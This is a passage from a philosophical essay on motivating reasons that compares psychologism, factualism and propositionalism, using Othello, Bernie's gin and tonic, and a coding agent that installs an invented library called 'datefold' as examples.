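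One possible reply is that Sally's belief is evidence of a bear, and so does favour running. Stout accepts that it might be evidence for a companion who is unsure, but he thinks it is redundant for Sally. Any grounds she has for her belief, such as a noise in the undergrowth, already give her a reason to run, and without grounds, the belief alone does not give her one. Similarly, one language model agent might reasonably give some weight to another's statement that datefold exists, but an agent that treated its own earlier statement about datefold as further evidence would be counting the same guess twice.

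A better reply is that someone can act on a mental state without thinking about it. When the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that there is an external world, he held up his hands and talked about them, not about his beliefs. Turri says that Moore was expressing his beliefs, which were part of his perspective on the world. Freitag says the same of Mary.

This reply protects the version of psychologism on which reasons are states, but not the version on which they are facts about the agent. If Sally acted in the light of the fact that she believed something, she would have to take that fact into account, and normally she does not. The reply also has a drawback for the first version, because its supporters must accept that Sally's reason for running is not the consideration she would give if asked why she should run.

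### Acting for a good reason

In *Practical Reality* (2000), Jonathan Dancy objects that psychologism makes it impossible to act for a good reason. He argues that a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that could count in favour of the action, which he calls the normative constraint. In the true case, datefold reads dates from spreadsheets, and this counts in favour of installing it. The agent seems to install it for that reason. But if the agent's motivating reason is a mental state, it acts for a different reason. Dancy thinks that a mental state could not be a good reason of this kind, because a state is not something that is or could be the case.

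The idea behind the constraint is hard to give up. *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* treats it as a platitude that people at least sometimes act for good reasons. The version of psychologism on which reasons are facts about the agent formally satisfies the constraint, since facts about a mind can favour actions. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most facts that people act on are not about their own minds.

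Mantel (2014), in *No reason for identity*, questions the assumption behind Dancy's objection that when someone acts for a normative reason, that reason is identical with the motivating reason. Mantel proposes instead that the motivating reason represents the normative reason. In the true case, the agent would act for a good reason because it acts on a belief whose content corresponds to the fact that favours the installation.

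The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this kind of reply is ambiguous. If the motivating reason is the content of the belief, agents can act for good reasons, but psychologism is false because a content is not a mental state. If the motivating reason is the state, the encyclopedia says it is doubtful that the reply engages with Dancy's objection at all.

That second criticism seems too quick. Someone can see a tree by having an experience that represents the tree and is connected to it in the right way, without the experience itself being a tree. Acting for a good reason might work similarly. Dancy would need a further argument that the motivating reason must be identical to the good reason.

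Turri instead replies that a mental state can itself be a good reason. A visual experience can be a good reason to believe that there is a rectangular surface ahead, and it may be good partly because of the lighting and the laws of optics, which are not in anyone's mind. This is plausible for beliefs but less convincing for actions. A reliable belief about datefold may make the agent reasonable in installing the library, but what counts in favor of installing it is still that it does the job.

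One could also accept the constraint and hold that normative reasons are mental states too. *Clearing space for extreme psychologism about reasons* rejects the common view that normative reasons are facts while motivating reasons are mental states, and argues that this more radical position deserves consideration. A supporter would have to explain how a danger can count against an action when nobody has any belief about it.

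Part of the disagreement may come from two uses of "motivating reason". Mantel (2016), in *How to be psychologistic about motivating but not about normative reasons*, argues that non-psychologists are right about motivating reasons in their sense, while causal theorists use the term for something else that is psychological. Frei similarly holds that non-psychologists are talking about what the agent takes to favour the action, while supporters of psychologism are talking about what explains it. He adds that the debate is not merely verbal, because many non-psychologists assume that what the agent takes to favour the action also explains it. If they are right, whatever Othello took to favour the killing must also explain it, but a falsehood does not seem able to do that.

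### The agent's reasons for installing and for checking

On Davidson's account, the agent in the false case has a pro-attitude towards actions that would help get the dates read, and believes that running the install command is such an action. This belief is about the command, so it differs slightly from the premise the agent wrote, which is that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets. That premise supports the belief about the command, along with other beliefs, such as that installing a library makes it available for use.

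The agent has a reason of the same kind in the true and lucky cases. The three versions involve separate mental states, but Turri points out that "the same reason" can mean the same in kind, just as two people who each own a Volkswagen Beetle have "the same car". Psychologism can therefore explain the command in the same way each time, whether or not the library exists. However, Davidson's list of suitable states includes knowing and perceiving as well as believing, and in the true case the agent may know that datefold is suitable, so the explanations are alike only if they rely on the belief that all three cases share.

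In all of the cases, only the existence of a suitable library, and not the agent's belief, could favour the installation. A developer who wants to know why the agent issued the command should therefore study the agent, but has to look at the library to find out whether the installation was a good idea.

Psychologism by itself does not distinguish the lucky case from the true one. Mantel's account can, because she suggests that acting for a normative reason plausibly requires a belief that is true because of the agent's competence, and the belief in the lucky case is true by chance. The agent's motivating reason would then be of the same kind in both cases, but the agent would act for the normative reason only in the true case.

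Now suppose the agent thinks of the name datefold but is unsure whether it is right. It writes that it is not certain such a package exists, and it looks the name up in the registry before installing anything. Here the fact that the agent is unsure does favour checking the name, and would do so even if datefold turned out to exist. The agent's reason is a fact about its own state, like that of the man who goes to a doctor because he believes somebody is following him.

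Non-psychologists can accept this, as they do for that man, but supporters of psychologism would describe both cases differently. Freitag says that a person who seeks treatment for paranoia acts on a second-order belief, a belief about his own beliefs. Similarly, the agent's reason for checking would be its belief that it is unsure, not the fact that it is unsure.

An agent's uncertainty might also lead it to check even if it has no belief about that uncertainty. Turri describes Nevil, who thinks that God exists only if there is no unnecessary suffering. Nevil suspends judgement about whether there is such suffering, so he also suspends judgement about whether God exists. If he came to believe that there is such suffering, he would conclude that God does not exist. The propositions would be the same, and only his attitude to one of them would have changed. His reason also cannot be the proposition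 that he is suspending judgement, because he might not have the concept of suspending judgement. Turri concludes that his reason is the mental state itself.

If this is right, an agent could check a registry because it has not made up its mind about datefold, even if it never represents that fact. A signal like the one Anthropic's researchers found for unfamiliar names might lead it to check. But a signal can make a lookup more likely without being a reason for it, just as tiredness can make a person more careless without being a reason for carelessness.

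An agent can also be wrong about its own uncertainty. It might write that it is unsure only because careful programmers often write this, even though nothing in the model amounts to being unsure. If it then checks the registry because of what it wrote, the check may be sensible, but the agent is again acting on a false premise.

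## The view that reasons are facts

Factualists accept that the agent in the false case issued the install command because it believed what it had written about datefold, but they deny that it did so for a reason. As Alvarez understands factualism, someone's reason for acting can be that something is so only if it is so. The fact can be about anything, including the agent's own mind, so factualists can say that the man who goes to a doctor because he believes that somebody is following him acts for a reason. They have difficulty with people like Othello, who seem to act for reasons although what they believe is false.

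### Apparent reasons

At the end of the play, Othello despairs when he learns that Iago lied to him. He now knows that Desdemona was faithful, so the consideration that moved him to kill her was false. Alvarez points out that he has learned nothing new about what he believed. A supporter of psychologism can explain his despair too, since anyone who acts on a belief may regret the act when the belief turns out to be false. But the example fits the view that Othello was moved by an allegation about Desdemona rather than by a fact about himself.

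Alvarez counts the allegation as only an apparent reason, since it was false. Othello was wrong both to believe it and to think that infidelity would favour killing Desdemona. The philosopher Derek Parfit also used the term, but he counted something as an apparent reason only if its being true would give the person a real reason, so on his definition Othello had no apparent reason.

Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of 'belief'*, argues that a consideration moves someone if she believes it and it seems to her to favour the action. A falsehood can meet both conditions, so it can move someone too. Suppose a woman gives her cousin money because he says he needs it for his rent, when he actually wants to buy a television. His supposed need moves her just as a real one would have. She had to believe in the need before it could move her, but it doesn't follow that her believing is what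 moved her, just as a shopper has to have money in order to pay, but pays with the money and not with her having it.

### Explaining an action without psychologism

The cousin did not need the money, so his needing it cannot explain the gift. The fact that the woman believed he needed it does explain the gift. Supporters of psychologism conclude that this fact, or her state of believing, was her reason. Alvarez rejects this inference by distinguishing motivating reasons from explanatory ones. In one of her examples, Sarah buys a new phone because she thinks someone has stolen her old one. The fact that she thinks so explains the purchase, but it was the supposed theft that motivated her.

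This distinction lets Alvarez hold both that explanations must be true and that people act on what they believe. Dancy gave up the first claim in *Practical Reality*. He thought that we can always explain an action by stating the consideration the agent acted on, so he had to accept that a falsehood can explain an action. In a later paper he held instead that Othello's killing of Desdemona is explained by the fact that he did it for the reason that she had been unfaithful. This can be a fact even though she had not been unfaithful. Alvarez finds this only slightly less paradoxical. Neither proposal is needed if what moves an agent need not explain the action.

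The same distinction helps show why people so often mention beliefs when they explain actions. If I say that a woman left because the concert had finished, or because she knew it had finished, I imply that it had. If I say that she left because she believed it had finished, I avoid implying this and suggest that she was wrong. For Alvarez, my choice of words depends on what I know about the concert and about her, but what moved her is the same each time.

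This is a good answer to the argument that psychologism must be true because true explanations of mistaken actions cite beliefs. It implies that an apparent reason moves an agent but never explains what the agent does, which may sound strange. But the explanation still mentions the apparent reason as what the agent believed, so anyone who understands the explanation also learns what moved the agent.

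### Bad reasons and fake ones

Turri objects that a bad reason is still a reason. We might say "That's not a knife" about a blunt knife, but we would only mean that it is a poor one. He describes a man, Dick, who misreads intelligence reports stating that Iraq does not possess nuclear weapons. Dick takes them to say that it does, and concludes that Iraq threatens the United States. Turri thinks that Dick obviously believes this for a reason.

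Alvarez agrees that there are bad reasons, such as a true consideration that other reasons outweigh. But she thinks a falsehood is not a reason at all, just as a forgery is not the real thing. For example, Martin Lang paid £100,000 in 2005 for a painting he took to be by Marc Chagall, and in 2014 the Chagall Committee in Paris declared it a fake. The painting may have been bad, but it was not a bad Chagall, because Chagall did not paint it.

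Her comparison with evidence is more helpful. Suppose the police arrest a man because they believe he was near the scene of a crime. If he was there, they have weak evidence against him. If the person near the scene was somebody else, they have no evidence, and they could not tell a prosecutor that they have weak evidence. Even so, saying that they arrested him "on no evidence" would be misleading, because people also say this of arbitrary arrests. Saying that Dick formed his belief "for no reason" is misleading in the same way, because it suggests that he formed it on a whim. This may be why Turri finds the claim obviously false.

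The forgery comparison illustrates factualism but cannot establish it. Turri and Alvarez disagree about whether reasons have to be true. If they do, a false consideration is a fake reason, and if they don't, it may be merely a bad one. Alvarez thinks this is not only a disagreement about words. She holds, as most philosophers do, that only truths can favour an action, so if falsehoods could be motivating reasons, "reason" would stand for two different sorts of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that whether falsehoods can be reasons depends on what is central to being a reason. They do not qualify if reasons must be able to explain things or to determine what someone ought to do, but they may qualify if reasons only have to serve as premises in reasoning.

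### Bernie's drink

Comesaña and McGrath argue in *Having False Reasons* that factualism cannot account for rational action. They start by distinguishing the reasons there are from the reasons a person has. If a building catches fire, there is a reason for everyone inside to leave, but someone who is unaware of the fire may be rational to stay. Only the reasons she has affect what it is rational for her to do.

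Comesaña and McGrath's main example is about Bernie, who is at a party where the bartender has put out glasses of gin and tonic and bottles of good Belgian ale. Bernie likes both, but he remembers how good the host's gin and tonics are and reaches for a glass. In Thirsty Bernie, the glass contains gin and tonic. In Deceived Bernie, the bartender has forgotten the gin, so the glass contains only tonic. They adapted the example from Bernard Williams's story of the man who drinks petrol, but they use tonic because a dangerous liquid might affect how sure Bernie needs to be about what is in the glass.

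The argument has four premises:

1. If it is rational for someone to do something, she has reasons that make it rational.
2. She does it rationally only if she does it on the basis of what makes it rational.
3. Bernie acts rationally in both cases.
4. The same consideration moves him in both cases.

Comesaña and McGrath conclude from the first two premises that anyone who acts rationally acts for reasons that she has and that make her action rational. Given the other two premises, the consideration that motivates Bernie must be such a reason in both cases. If reasons can be false, that reason is that the glass contains gin and tonic. A factualist has to find some fact that, in both cases, motivates Bernie and makes his choice rational.

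They use "rational" to mean more than "consistent". If someone believes, against the evidence, that the earth is flat and not round, her beliefs are consistent but not rational in their sense.

### Three substitute facts

Bernie's reason might be the fact that he believes the glass contains gin and tonic. But he is thinking about the drink, not about his beliefs. The fact that he believes this would also favour reaching for the glass only in combination with facts about how reliable his beliefs are, and he is not thinking about those either.

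Bernie's reason might instead be that the glass probably contains gin and tonic. Comesaña and McGrath doubt that he has any belief about probabilities. If he thought aloud, he would say that this is gin and tonic, not that it probably is. They add that "probably contains gin and tonic" is a weaker reason than "contains gin and tonic", so on this view Bernie would be less rational when he is deceived than when he isn't.

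The third candidate is the evidence that the glass contains gin and tonic. The liquid is clear, there is a slice of lemon on the rim, and the host implied that gin and tonic was on offer. Bernie probably believes all this, and it does favour reaching for the glass. But Comesaña and McGrath think that he acts on his conclusion about the drink rather than on this evidence, and that the evidence is again a weaker reason than the conclusion. Some of his beliefs about the evidence could also be false. The lemon might be plastic, or he might have misunderstood the host.

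The complaint about weakness is less convincing than the complaint about what Bernie has in mind. Suppose a gin and tonic is worth 10 units to him, an ale 9 and plain tonic nothing, and he knows that the bottle contains ale. His evidence is the same in both cases. If it gives the glass an 85 per cent chance of containing gin and tonic, reaching for the glass is worth 8.5, and he should take the ale in both cases. If the chance is 95 per cent, reaching for the glass is worth 9.5, and he should do that in both. A factualist who uses the probability in both cases can therefore say that Bernie is equally rational in each, but cannot easily say that the probability is what moves him.

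Some later factualists have appealed to facts about how things appear. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Rationality, Appearances, and Apparent Facts*, argues against two versions of this idea. Errol Lord accepts that an appearance is a weaker reason than the corresponding fact, but says that a deceived person's opposing reasons are weaker too, so the balance stays the same. González de Prado Salas objects that this does not work if the deception affects only one side. If a person's eyes deceive her but her hearing is reliable, only the reasons she gets from sight lose weight, so an action that was rational may no longer be. Benjamin Kiesewetter holds that the appearance is as strong a reason as the fact would have been. González de Prado Salas replies that the look of a drink favours drinking it only if it is reliably connected with something good about drinking it, such as quenching thirst.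 For someone whose appearances are systematically misleading, there is no such connection.

### Excuses and conclusions drawn too quickly

A factualist could stop looking for a substitute and say that Bernie does not act rationally in the deceived case, but that his ignorance excuses him. Comesaña and McGrath ask what it would have been rational for him to do instead. He knows the bottle contains good ale, so presumably he should have taken the ale. But that choice would make no sense to someone who slightly prefers gin and tonic and has excellent evidence that the glass contains it.

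They also doubt that an excuse is always available. People who appeal to excuses usually say that the agent reasonably took herself to have a good reason. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn does not turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Suppose Huck is moved by the thought that Jim is a human being, although he doesn't regard this as a good reason. Now suppose Jim is really a robot Martians built to study humanity. Huck would then be acting on a falsehood that he doesn't regard as a good reason, so this excuse would not fit him, even if his action still seemed rational.

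Another option, more promising than Comesaña and McGrath allow, is to reject the second premise. Suppose Jack sees Jill wearing a Niagara Falls T-shirt, jumps to the conclusion that she has been there, and starts talking to her about the falls. The shirt, which may have been a present, doesn't justify his conclusion, but it is a good enough reason to start the conversation. Jack seems to act rationally, though he acts on his conclusion and not on the shirt. Perhaps Bernie likewise acts rationally because of how the glass looks, though he acts on his conclusion about its contents. Comesaña and McGrath answer that the look of the glass is too weak a reason to outweigh the reason to choose the ale. But if Bernie's evidence is strong enough to make his choice rational in the first case, it is hard to see why the same evidence is too weak in the second.

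### Alvarez on acting rationally

Alvarez replies more directly. In her retelling, Ernie's glass contains gin and tonic and Bernie's contains petrol and tonic. She accepts that they are equally rational to reach for their glasses and that the same belief moves them both. But she holds that only Ernie acts for a reason, while Bernie acts for an apparent reason. She concludes that a person can act rationally without acting for a reason. It is enough to act on beliefs that would favour the action if they were true.

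This condition would be too weak on its own, because a person can act sensibly on an absurd belief. Alvarez therefore adds that the agent must have formed the beliefs rationally. Comesaña and McGrath need a similar condition, so the addition does not put her at a disadvantage. On her account, Bernie's choice is rational because the look of the glass and the bartender's word made it reasonable for him to believe what he did.

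Comesaña and McGrath might object that a falsehood that makes an action rational plays the role of a reason and should be called one. Drake develops a similar thought in *Motivating Reason to Slow the Factive Turn in Epistemology*. Edmund keeps to the edge of a frozen pond because Edna has told him that the ice in the middle is thin, and it looks thin to him, but it is not. Drake argues that a mistake like this about a plain matter of fact need not make an action irrational. Keeping to the edge is also the appropriate response to the consideration that the ice is thin. Drake challenges factualists to explain how a response can be appropriate to a consideration that does not favour it.

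Alvarez's account has an answer, which is that a response is appropriate to a consideration if the consideration would favour that response if it were true. Thin ice would favour keeping to the edge, but the ice on Edmund's pond isn't thin, so its supposed thinness doesn't favour anything. Drake suggests that favouring might be like logical implication, which can hold between two falsehoods, and points out that "If it is raining, I should bring an umbrella" can be true in dry weather. But in dry weather the sentence doesn't give anybody a reason to bring an umbrella. It only describes what would be a reason if it rained.

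González de Prado Salas gives another argument for separating what is rational from what the facts favour. Alice sees that there is an electrical fire in her kitchen and pours water on it, which is dangerous. It may be reasonable for her to treat the fire as a reason to pour water, although it is not one. She is right that there is a fire, so the mistake does not seem to lie in her premise. But she presumably also believes, falsely, that water would put the fire out safely. Alvarez has to include this second belief to call Alice rational, because an electrical fire by itself would not favour using water. The case therefore adds less to Alvarez's reply than it first seems to.

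Comesaña and McGrath also argue from feelings. In both of their cases, Bernie might sincerely say, "I'm glad the glasses contain gin and tonic." Even when he is deceived, he is glad about something, and much gladder than he would be merely because a glass looked right. They conclude that he can be rationally glad about something false, and that this falsehood is a reason he has for being glad. A factualist can accept the first conclusion and reject the second, since what Bernie is glad about could be only an apparent reason for gladness, just as it is only an apparent reason for reaching for a glass.

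The main drawback of Alvarez's reply is that acting rationally no longer guarantees that anything favours the action. This may seem to make rationality less important, since to call someone irrational is to criticise her. González de Prado Salas, who also thinks that rationality consists in responding to apparent reasons, accepts this consequence. He holds that people can deserve criticism without having acted against their reasons, and praise without having acted in line with them. This is plausible, since we would not criticise Bernie for reaching for the tonic, and we might well criticise him if he had grabbed a glass at random and happened to get gin.

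It would also be a problem if acting rationally required beliefs about reasons. *What apparent reasons appear to be* cites Parfit's observation that people can act rationally without such beliefs. González de Prado Salas suggests that being in a position to treat a consideration as a reason may be enough. On that view, a coding agent could act on an apparent reason without thinking about reasons at all.

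### What moves the agent to install datefold

According to factualism, the agent in the false case installs datefold for no reason. It acts on the apparent reason that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets, and the fact that it believes this explains why it runs the command. It does have a real reason for part of what it does, since the user's request for the dates favours looking for a way to read them. But the request would favour installing datefold only if datefold could read them.

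In the lucky case, the agent's premise is true, and on Alvarez's account a true belief that moves someone to act is a reason. The agent would therefore act for a reason in the lucky case but not in the false one, although it made up the name both times. Alvarez says her view would need to change if Hyman is right that people can act only for reasons they know. The agent in the lucky case would then not act for a reason. It would not act for an apparent reason either, because Alvarez defines apparent reasons as falsehoods, so a factualist who agrees with Hyman needs a third description of the case.

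The argument about Bernie does not transfer directly to the false case, because Bernie has good evidence about his drink, whereas the agent guessed the name of a library. If guessing is not a rational way to reach a belief, then the agent does not act rationally according to either Alvarez or Comesaña and McGrath. For a closer parallel, suppose the agent first reads a documentation page that describes datefold as a library for reading dates from spreadsheets. In one version the page is accurate. In the other, the library's developers have advertised this feature but not yet written it. Installing datefold seems equally rational in both versions.

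One of the substitute facts may work better here than it did for Bernie. If the agent writes that, according to the documentation, datefold reads dates from spreadsheets, it may be acting on the fact that the documentation lists this feature, which is a real reason to try the library. If it writes only that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets, a factualist needs Alvarez's reply.

### The same premise in different internal states

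The fourth premise, that the same consideration moves the agent each time, may also look doubtful for a language model. Anthropic's researchers found different internal signals for familiar and unfamiliar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose a coding agent's signals differ in this way between a library it has learned about and one it has made up. The agent would then be in different internal states in the true and false cases, even though it writes the same sentence in both.

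Comesaña and McGrath consider a similar difference in people. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that knowing something is itself a mental state. If he is right, Bernie is in one mental state when he knows that the glass contains gin and tonic and in another when he falsely believes it. Comesaña and McGrath reply that the same consideration motivates him in both cases, because the two states have the same content. Two different states of a model could likewise have the content that datefold reads dates from spreadsheets. The difference matters more for psychologism, which holds that the state itself is the reason. Its supporters would have to decide whether the two states are similar enough to count as the same kind of reason.

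The signals would threaten the fourth premise if they changed what the agent believed. An agent with a strong signal for an unfamiliar name might believe only that datefold probably exists, even if it wrote the sentence without "probably". A researcher could test for this by varying the signal's strength while keeping the written sentence fixed. If the agent started checking the registry as the signal grew stronger, this would be some evidence that it had been acting on a more tentative premise than the one it wrote. However, the signal might also affect checking without changing any belief.

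A difference in signals could instead count against the third premise, that the agent is equally rational in both cases. An agent that has a usable sign of its own ignorance and installs the library anyway is like a version of Bernie who has heard that the bartender often forgets the gin. He might still be moved by the same consideration, but relying on it would be less reasonable.

The invented name also makes it difficult to say that the agent believes the same thing in the true and false cases. In the false case, there is no library for its belief to be about, whereas Bernie's glass exists in both of his cases and Othello's belief is about a real woman. Alvarez accepts calling what people believe a proposition, provided that propositions are roughly what Gottlob Frege called thoughts, and not combinations of objects and relations, as Bertrand Russell took them to be. On Russell's conception,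 the proposition the agent believes in the true case would include the library itself. There would be no such proposition to believe in the false case, so the agent would not believe the same thing each time, even though it would write the same sentence.

One way to avoid this problem is to describe the premise more fully, as the claim that a package named "datefold" exists and reads dates from spreadsheets. The agent can believe this whether or not the package exists, so the same consideration can motivate the agent in both cases.

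## The view that reasons can be false propositions

Propositionalists agree with Alvarez that a false premise moved the agent to install datefold, but they think this premise was the agent's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dancy, Mark Schroeder, Keshav Singh, and Comesaña and McGrath among those who hold a view of this kind.

### Having a reason when there is none

The view sounds less strange if we distinguish the reasons there are from the reasons a person has. Schroeder calls the first objective reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action. He calls the second subjective reasons, which are things a person believes that may make the action reasonable. People can act reasonably on false beliefs, so a subjective reason can be false. Suppose a man has good evidence that his office is on fire, but it isn't. On Comesaña and McGrath's view, he has a reason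 to leave, namely that the office is on fire, although there is no such reason.

Dancy accepts that people can act on falsehoods but doubts that reasons are propositions. A proposition is abstract and represents the world as being a certain way. The rain itself, rather than a representation of it, seems to favour taking an umbrella, so Dancy holds that reasons are "ways the world is". This phrase suits true beliefs better than false ones, because a false "way the world is" would have to be a way the world could have been but isn't, which philosophers call a state of affairs that does not obtain. In Othello's case, it would be Desdemona's having been unfaithful. Since this never happened, it is hard to see how it is any less abstract than a proposition. But most arguments about false reasons are the same on either view, so "proposition" can stand for both.

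### Treating a consideration as a reason

People believe many things that they never act on, so a propositionalist has to say what makes a believed proposition someone's reason for acting. Singh gives the most developed answer, in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*. A proposition is someone's reason for an action if she represents it as a normative reason for the action, and this representation explains, in the right way, why she does it. For example, Jordy represents two considerations as normative reasons to volunteer at a charity: it would help others, and it would impress someone he is attracted to. Only his representation of the second explains why he volunteers, so only the second is his reason.

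To represent something as a reason on this account, an agent must apply the concept of counting in favour, but she needs no word for it and need not think the action is best overall. Singh even allows that she can act on a proposition she does not believe.

One objection is that people sometimes act on what they regard as bad reasons. Luke goes downstairs again to check that he has locked his front door, although he knows this is irrational. Singh replies that either Luke still represents the chance that he forgot as favouring another check, or a compulsion is driving him and he isn't acting for a reason. The reply is plausible for Luke, but it makes the account hard to test, because Singh can describe any apparent counterexample in one of these two ways.

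Singh also argues that a theory of motivating reasons must allow for two kinds of mistake. The first is acting on a truth that doesn't favour the action, as when a hiker meets a mountain lion and decides to fight it because mountain lions are dangerous. The second is acting on a falsehood that would favour the action if it were true, as when Alice takes allergy medicine because she wrongly thinks she is having an allergic reaction. Both people seem to act for a reason, though not a good one, and Singh objects that factualists can say this only about the hiker. As with Othello, a factualist can reply that Alice acts for an apparent reason, which is different from acting on a whim.

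Singh also argues from cases in which the world changes without the agent noticing. Rodrigo's aunt is due to land at 5 pm, so he concludes that she will be ready for pickup at around 5.30. A few seconds later the airline delays her flight by an hour. Rodrigo still believes she will be ready then, but according to factualism he no longer believes it for a reason, although nothing in his mind has changed. Singh thinks that a person's motivating reasons can't change unless something in her mind changes too.

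A factualist can accept much of this and say that the same thing moves Rodrigo before and after the delay, but that it was a reason before and is only an apparent reason afterwards. Similarly, a belief can stop being true without any change in the believer. Singh already allows that a good reason can stop being good in this way, so he needs a further argument that it cannot also stop being a reason.

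### Why false reasons sound wrong

The main difficulty for propositionalism is that stating a false reason can sound like a contradiction. In 1975 Peter Unger gave the example "His reason was that the store was going to close, but it wasn't", and called such remarks inconsistent. If he is right, "his reason was that" is factive, like "he knows that", and a falsehood can never be anyone's reason. Alvarez contrasts reasons with beliefs. Suppose Ellie pushes you because she thinks you are stepping on her toes, when somebody else is. We can say that Ellie believes you are stepping on her toes, although you are not, but it sounds odd to say that her reason is that you are stepping on her toes, although you are not.

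Comesaña and McGrath agree that such remarks can mislead. Suppose a woman turns down a job because she wrongly believes that she has another offer. If you tell people that her reason was that she had another offer, they will assume that she had one. They will also assume it if you say that this wasn't her reason, or that maybe it was. Linguists call this kind of assumption a presupposition. "It was John who broke the vase" and "It wasn't John who broke the vase" both presuppose that somebody broke the vase, and the first sentence also entails it. Factualists can likewise say that the remark about the woman's reason presupposes that she had another offer because the remark could not be true otherwise.

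Comesaña and McGrath reply that this presupposition is easier to remove than it would be if "her reason was that" were factive. If everyone knows that the woman had no other offer, a speaker can say that her reason was that she had another offer without anyone taking this to mean that she had one. A speaker can also say that this was her reason and then add that her source was lying. By contrast, nobody can sensibly say that Sally knows that John broke the vase and then add that no one broke it.

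They suggest that the presupposition comes from the woman's belief. A statement of her reason entails that she believed she had another offer, though this isn't its main point. People are usually right about whether they have a job offer, so listeners infer that she had one. The inference is weaker when the belief is unlikely to be true. We can say that a man's reason for storing a year's worth of food is that the government is about to unleash a reign of terror, without suggesting that it is.

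This would explain why Unger's sentence sounds bad. The speaker denies that the store was going to close without saying anything about the belief that led us to assume it was. "His reason was that the store was going to close, but he had misread the sign" sounds much better. The explanation assumes that people believe the reasons they act on. If Singh is right that they need not, the background assumption would have to be weaker, perhaps that they treat the proposition as true.

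Drake (2017), in *The (Ir)relevance of Truth to Rationality*, traces some of the oddity of giving a falsehood as one's reason to a puzzle of G. E. Moore's. It is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. Similarly, if I say "My reason for giving him money is that he needs it, although he doesn't", I imply both that I believe he needs it and that I don't. The oddity should therefore fade when I talk about the past or about other people, and Drake thinks that it does, as in "My reason was that he needed the money, though I now see that he didn't." If "reason" were factive, this sentence should sound as bad as the present-tense version.

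This is good evidence about what people say of their own present reasons, but Unger's sentence is in the past tense and about somebody else. Drake's explanation predicts little trouble with such sentences, so propositionalists still need Comesaña and McGrath's explanation of Unger's.

Alvarez accepts that we can make sense of such remarks by hearing them as reports of what the agent would have said, with the addition that the agent was wrong. But she points out that they need this interpretation, whereas remarks about false beliefs do not. Drake argues that after we learn the ice on Edmund's pond is thick, we reject "The ice is thin" as a claim about the pond but still accept it as a statement of his reason. Alvarez can reply that we accept it only as a statement of his apparent reason.

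People also say things like "I knew I would win, but I lost", and few philosophers conclude that people can know falsehoods. Comesaña and McGrath note that someone who learns the truth will usually concede that he didn't know after all. It is less clear what the woman would say about her reason for turning down the job. She might say her reason was that she had another offer, and add that she had been misinformed, or she might say only that she thought she had one. Ordinary usage therefore makes it reasonable to talk of false reasons when the mistake is clear, but doesn't establish that such talk is literally true.

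### From having a reason to there being one

A short argument for factualism does not depend on how these sentences sound. Comesaña and McGrath state it in four steps, which in the woman's case would be:

1. That she has another offer is a reason she has to turn down the job.
2. So it is a reason for her to turn down the job.
3. So there is a reason for her to turn down the job, namely that she has another offer.
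4. So she has another offer.

They think "there is" has two meanings in the third step. It can mean that there is such a consideration, true or false, or that there is one and it is true. If it has the weaker meaning, the third step follows from the second, but the fourth does not follow from the third. If it has the stronger meaning, the fourth step follows from the third, but the third does not follow from the second. They compare this with scientific explanations. If two scientists propose rival explanations of a result, there are two explanations of it, though at most one may be true.

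Alvarez replies that the third step is the claim that there is a consideration in favour of turning down the job and that this consideration is a reason. She concludes that Comesaña and McGrath have not avoided the principle they set out to reject, which is that a reason someone has must also be a reason there is.

This reply is not decisive, because Comesaña and McGrath can accept the principle in its weaker sense and still deny that the reason must be true. But the weaker sense has the unwelcome implication that there is always a reason to leave any building, namely that it is on fire, even when there is no fire and nobody believes there is one. Comesaña and McGrath come close to accepting this. They say that there are many considerations for and against any action, and that we want to find out which are true.

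Propositionalists can avoid this consequence by rejecting the second step. Schroeder argues against the assumption behind it, which he calls the "factoring account" because it divides having a reason into there being a reason and the person's having it. Singh's account of motivating reasons suggests a similar answer. The woman represents the other offer as favouring her decision, but that doesn't make the offer a normative reason for it.

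On this view, the reason for which someone acts may be no reason to act. Dancy accepts this in *Practical Reality*, where he writes of "a reason that is no reason", meaning no good reason. The phrase is less paradoxical than it sounds, since it can mean a motivating reason that is not a normative one. But factualists can fairly ask why we should call something a reason when the agent only takes it to be one. We don't call an innocent suspect a culprit just because the police take him to be one.

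### Dancy's accounts of explanation

Propositionalists also have to say how a false reason can explain an action. Dancy posed the problem using Edmund's skating in a 2014 paper, which Drake quotes. If we explain what people do by giving their reasons, thin ice should explain why Edmund stays near the edge of the pond, but there is no thin ice.

In *Practical Reality*, Dancy considered the ordinary explanation that Edmund kept to the edge because he believed the ice was thin. This seems to explain the action by a fact about Edmund's mind. Dancy proposed an appositional reading, on which the sentence means that Edmund kept to the edge because the ice was thin, as he believed. On this reading, Edmund's reason is about the ice. The phrase "as he believed" is a comment on that reason, not part of it, and shows that the speaker isn't vouching for its truth.

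This reading fits the way people deliberate, since Edmund was thinking about the ice and not about his beliefs. But if "as he believed" is only a comment, we should be able to leave it out, and the sentence that remains, "Edmund kept to the edge because the ice was thin", is false. We could treat the phrase like "according to Edmund", which removes the speaker's commitment. But then the sentence only reports Edmund's explanation, and we still have no explanation of our own.

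Dancy claimed in 2000 that such explanations need not be factive. This would solve the problem, but few philosophers have accepted it. As Drake points out, a baseball can't explain a broken window if there was no baseball, and it is hard to see why explanations of actions should be different.

Dancy's 2014 account explains Edmund's skating by the fact that he did it for the reason that the ice was thin. The whole statement can be true even if the clause about the ice is false, just as "Edmund believes that the ice is thin" can be true when the ice is thick. The explanation is therefore factive, but the false reason no longer explains the skating.

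Constantine Sandis, whom Drake also quotes, argues that a false reason does not even contribute to the explanation. "This was her cat" can explain why an animal followed a woman home, but the cat itself is not the explanation. Drake replies that the explanation needs the content of the reason. Edmund's belief about the ice helps explain his skating, while his belief that George Washington was the first US president does not. Drake is right about this, but it doesn't favour propositionalism, because factualists also have to mention what Edmund believed.

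Dancy's revised account has one advantage over an explanation that cites only Edmund's belief, which is that it specifies the consideration he acted on. Edmund might have believed that the ice was thin but kept to the edge to talk to a friend, and Dancy's statement rules this out. Factualists will reply that the statement is false, since they deny that anyone can act for the reason that the ice was thin when it wasn't. So Dancy's account makes propositionalism compatible with factive explanation, but it gives factualists no independent reason to change their minds.

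### The agent's reason in the three cases

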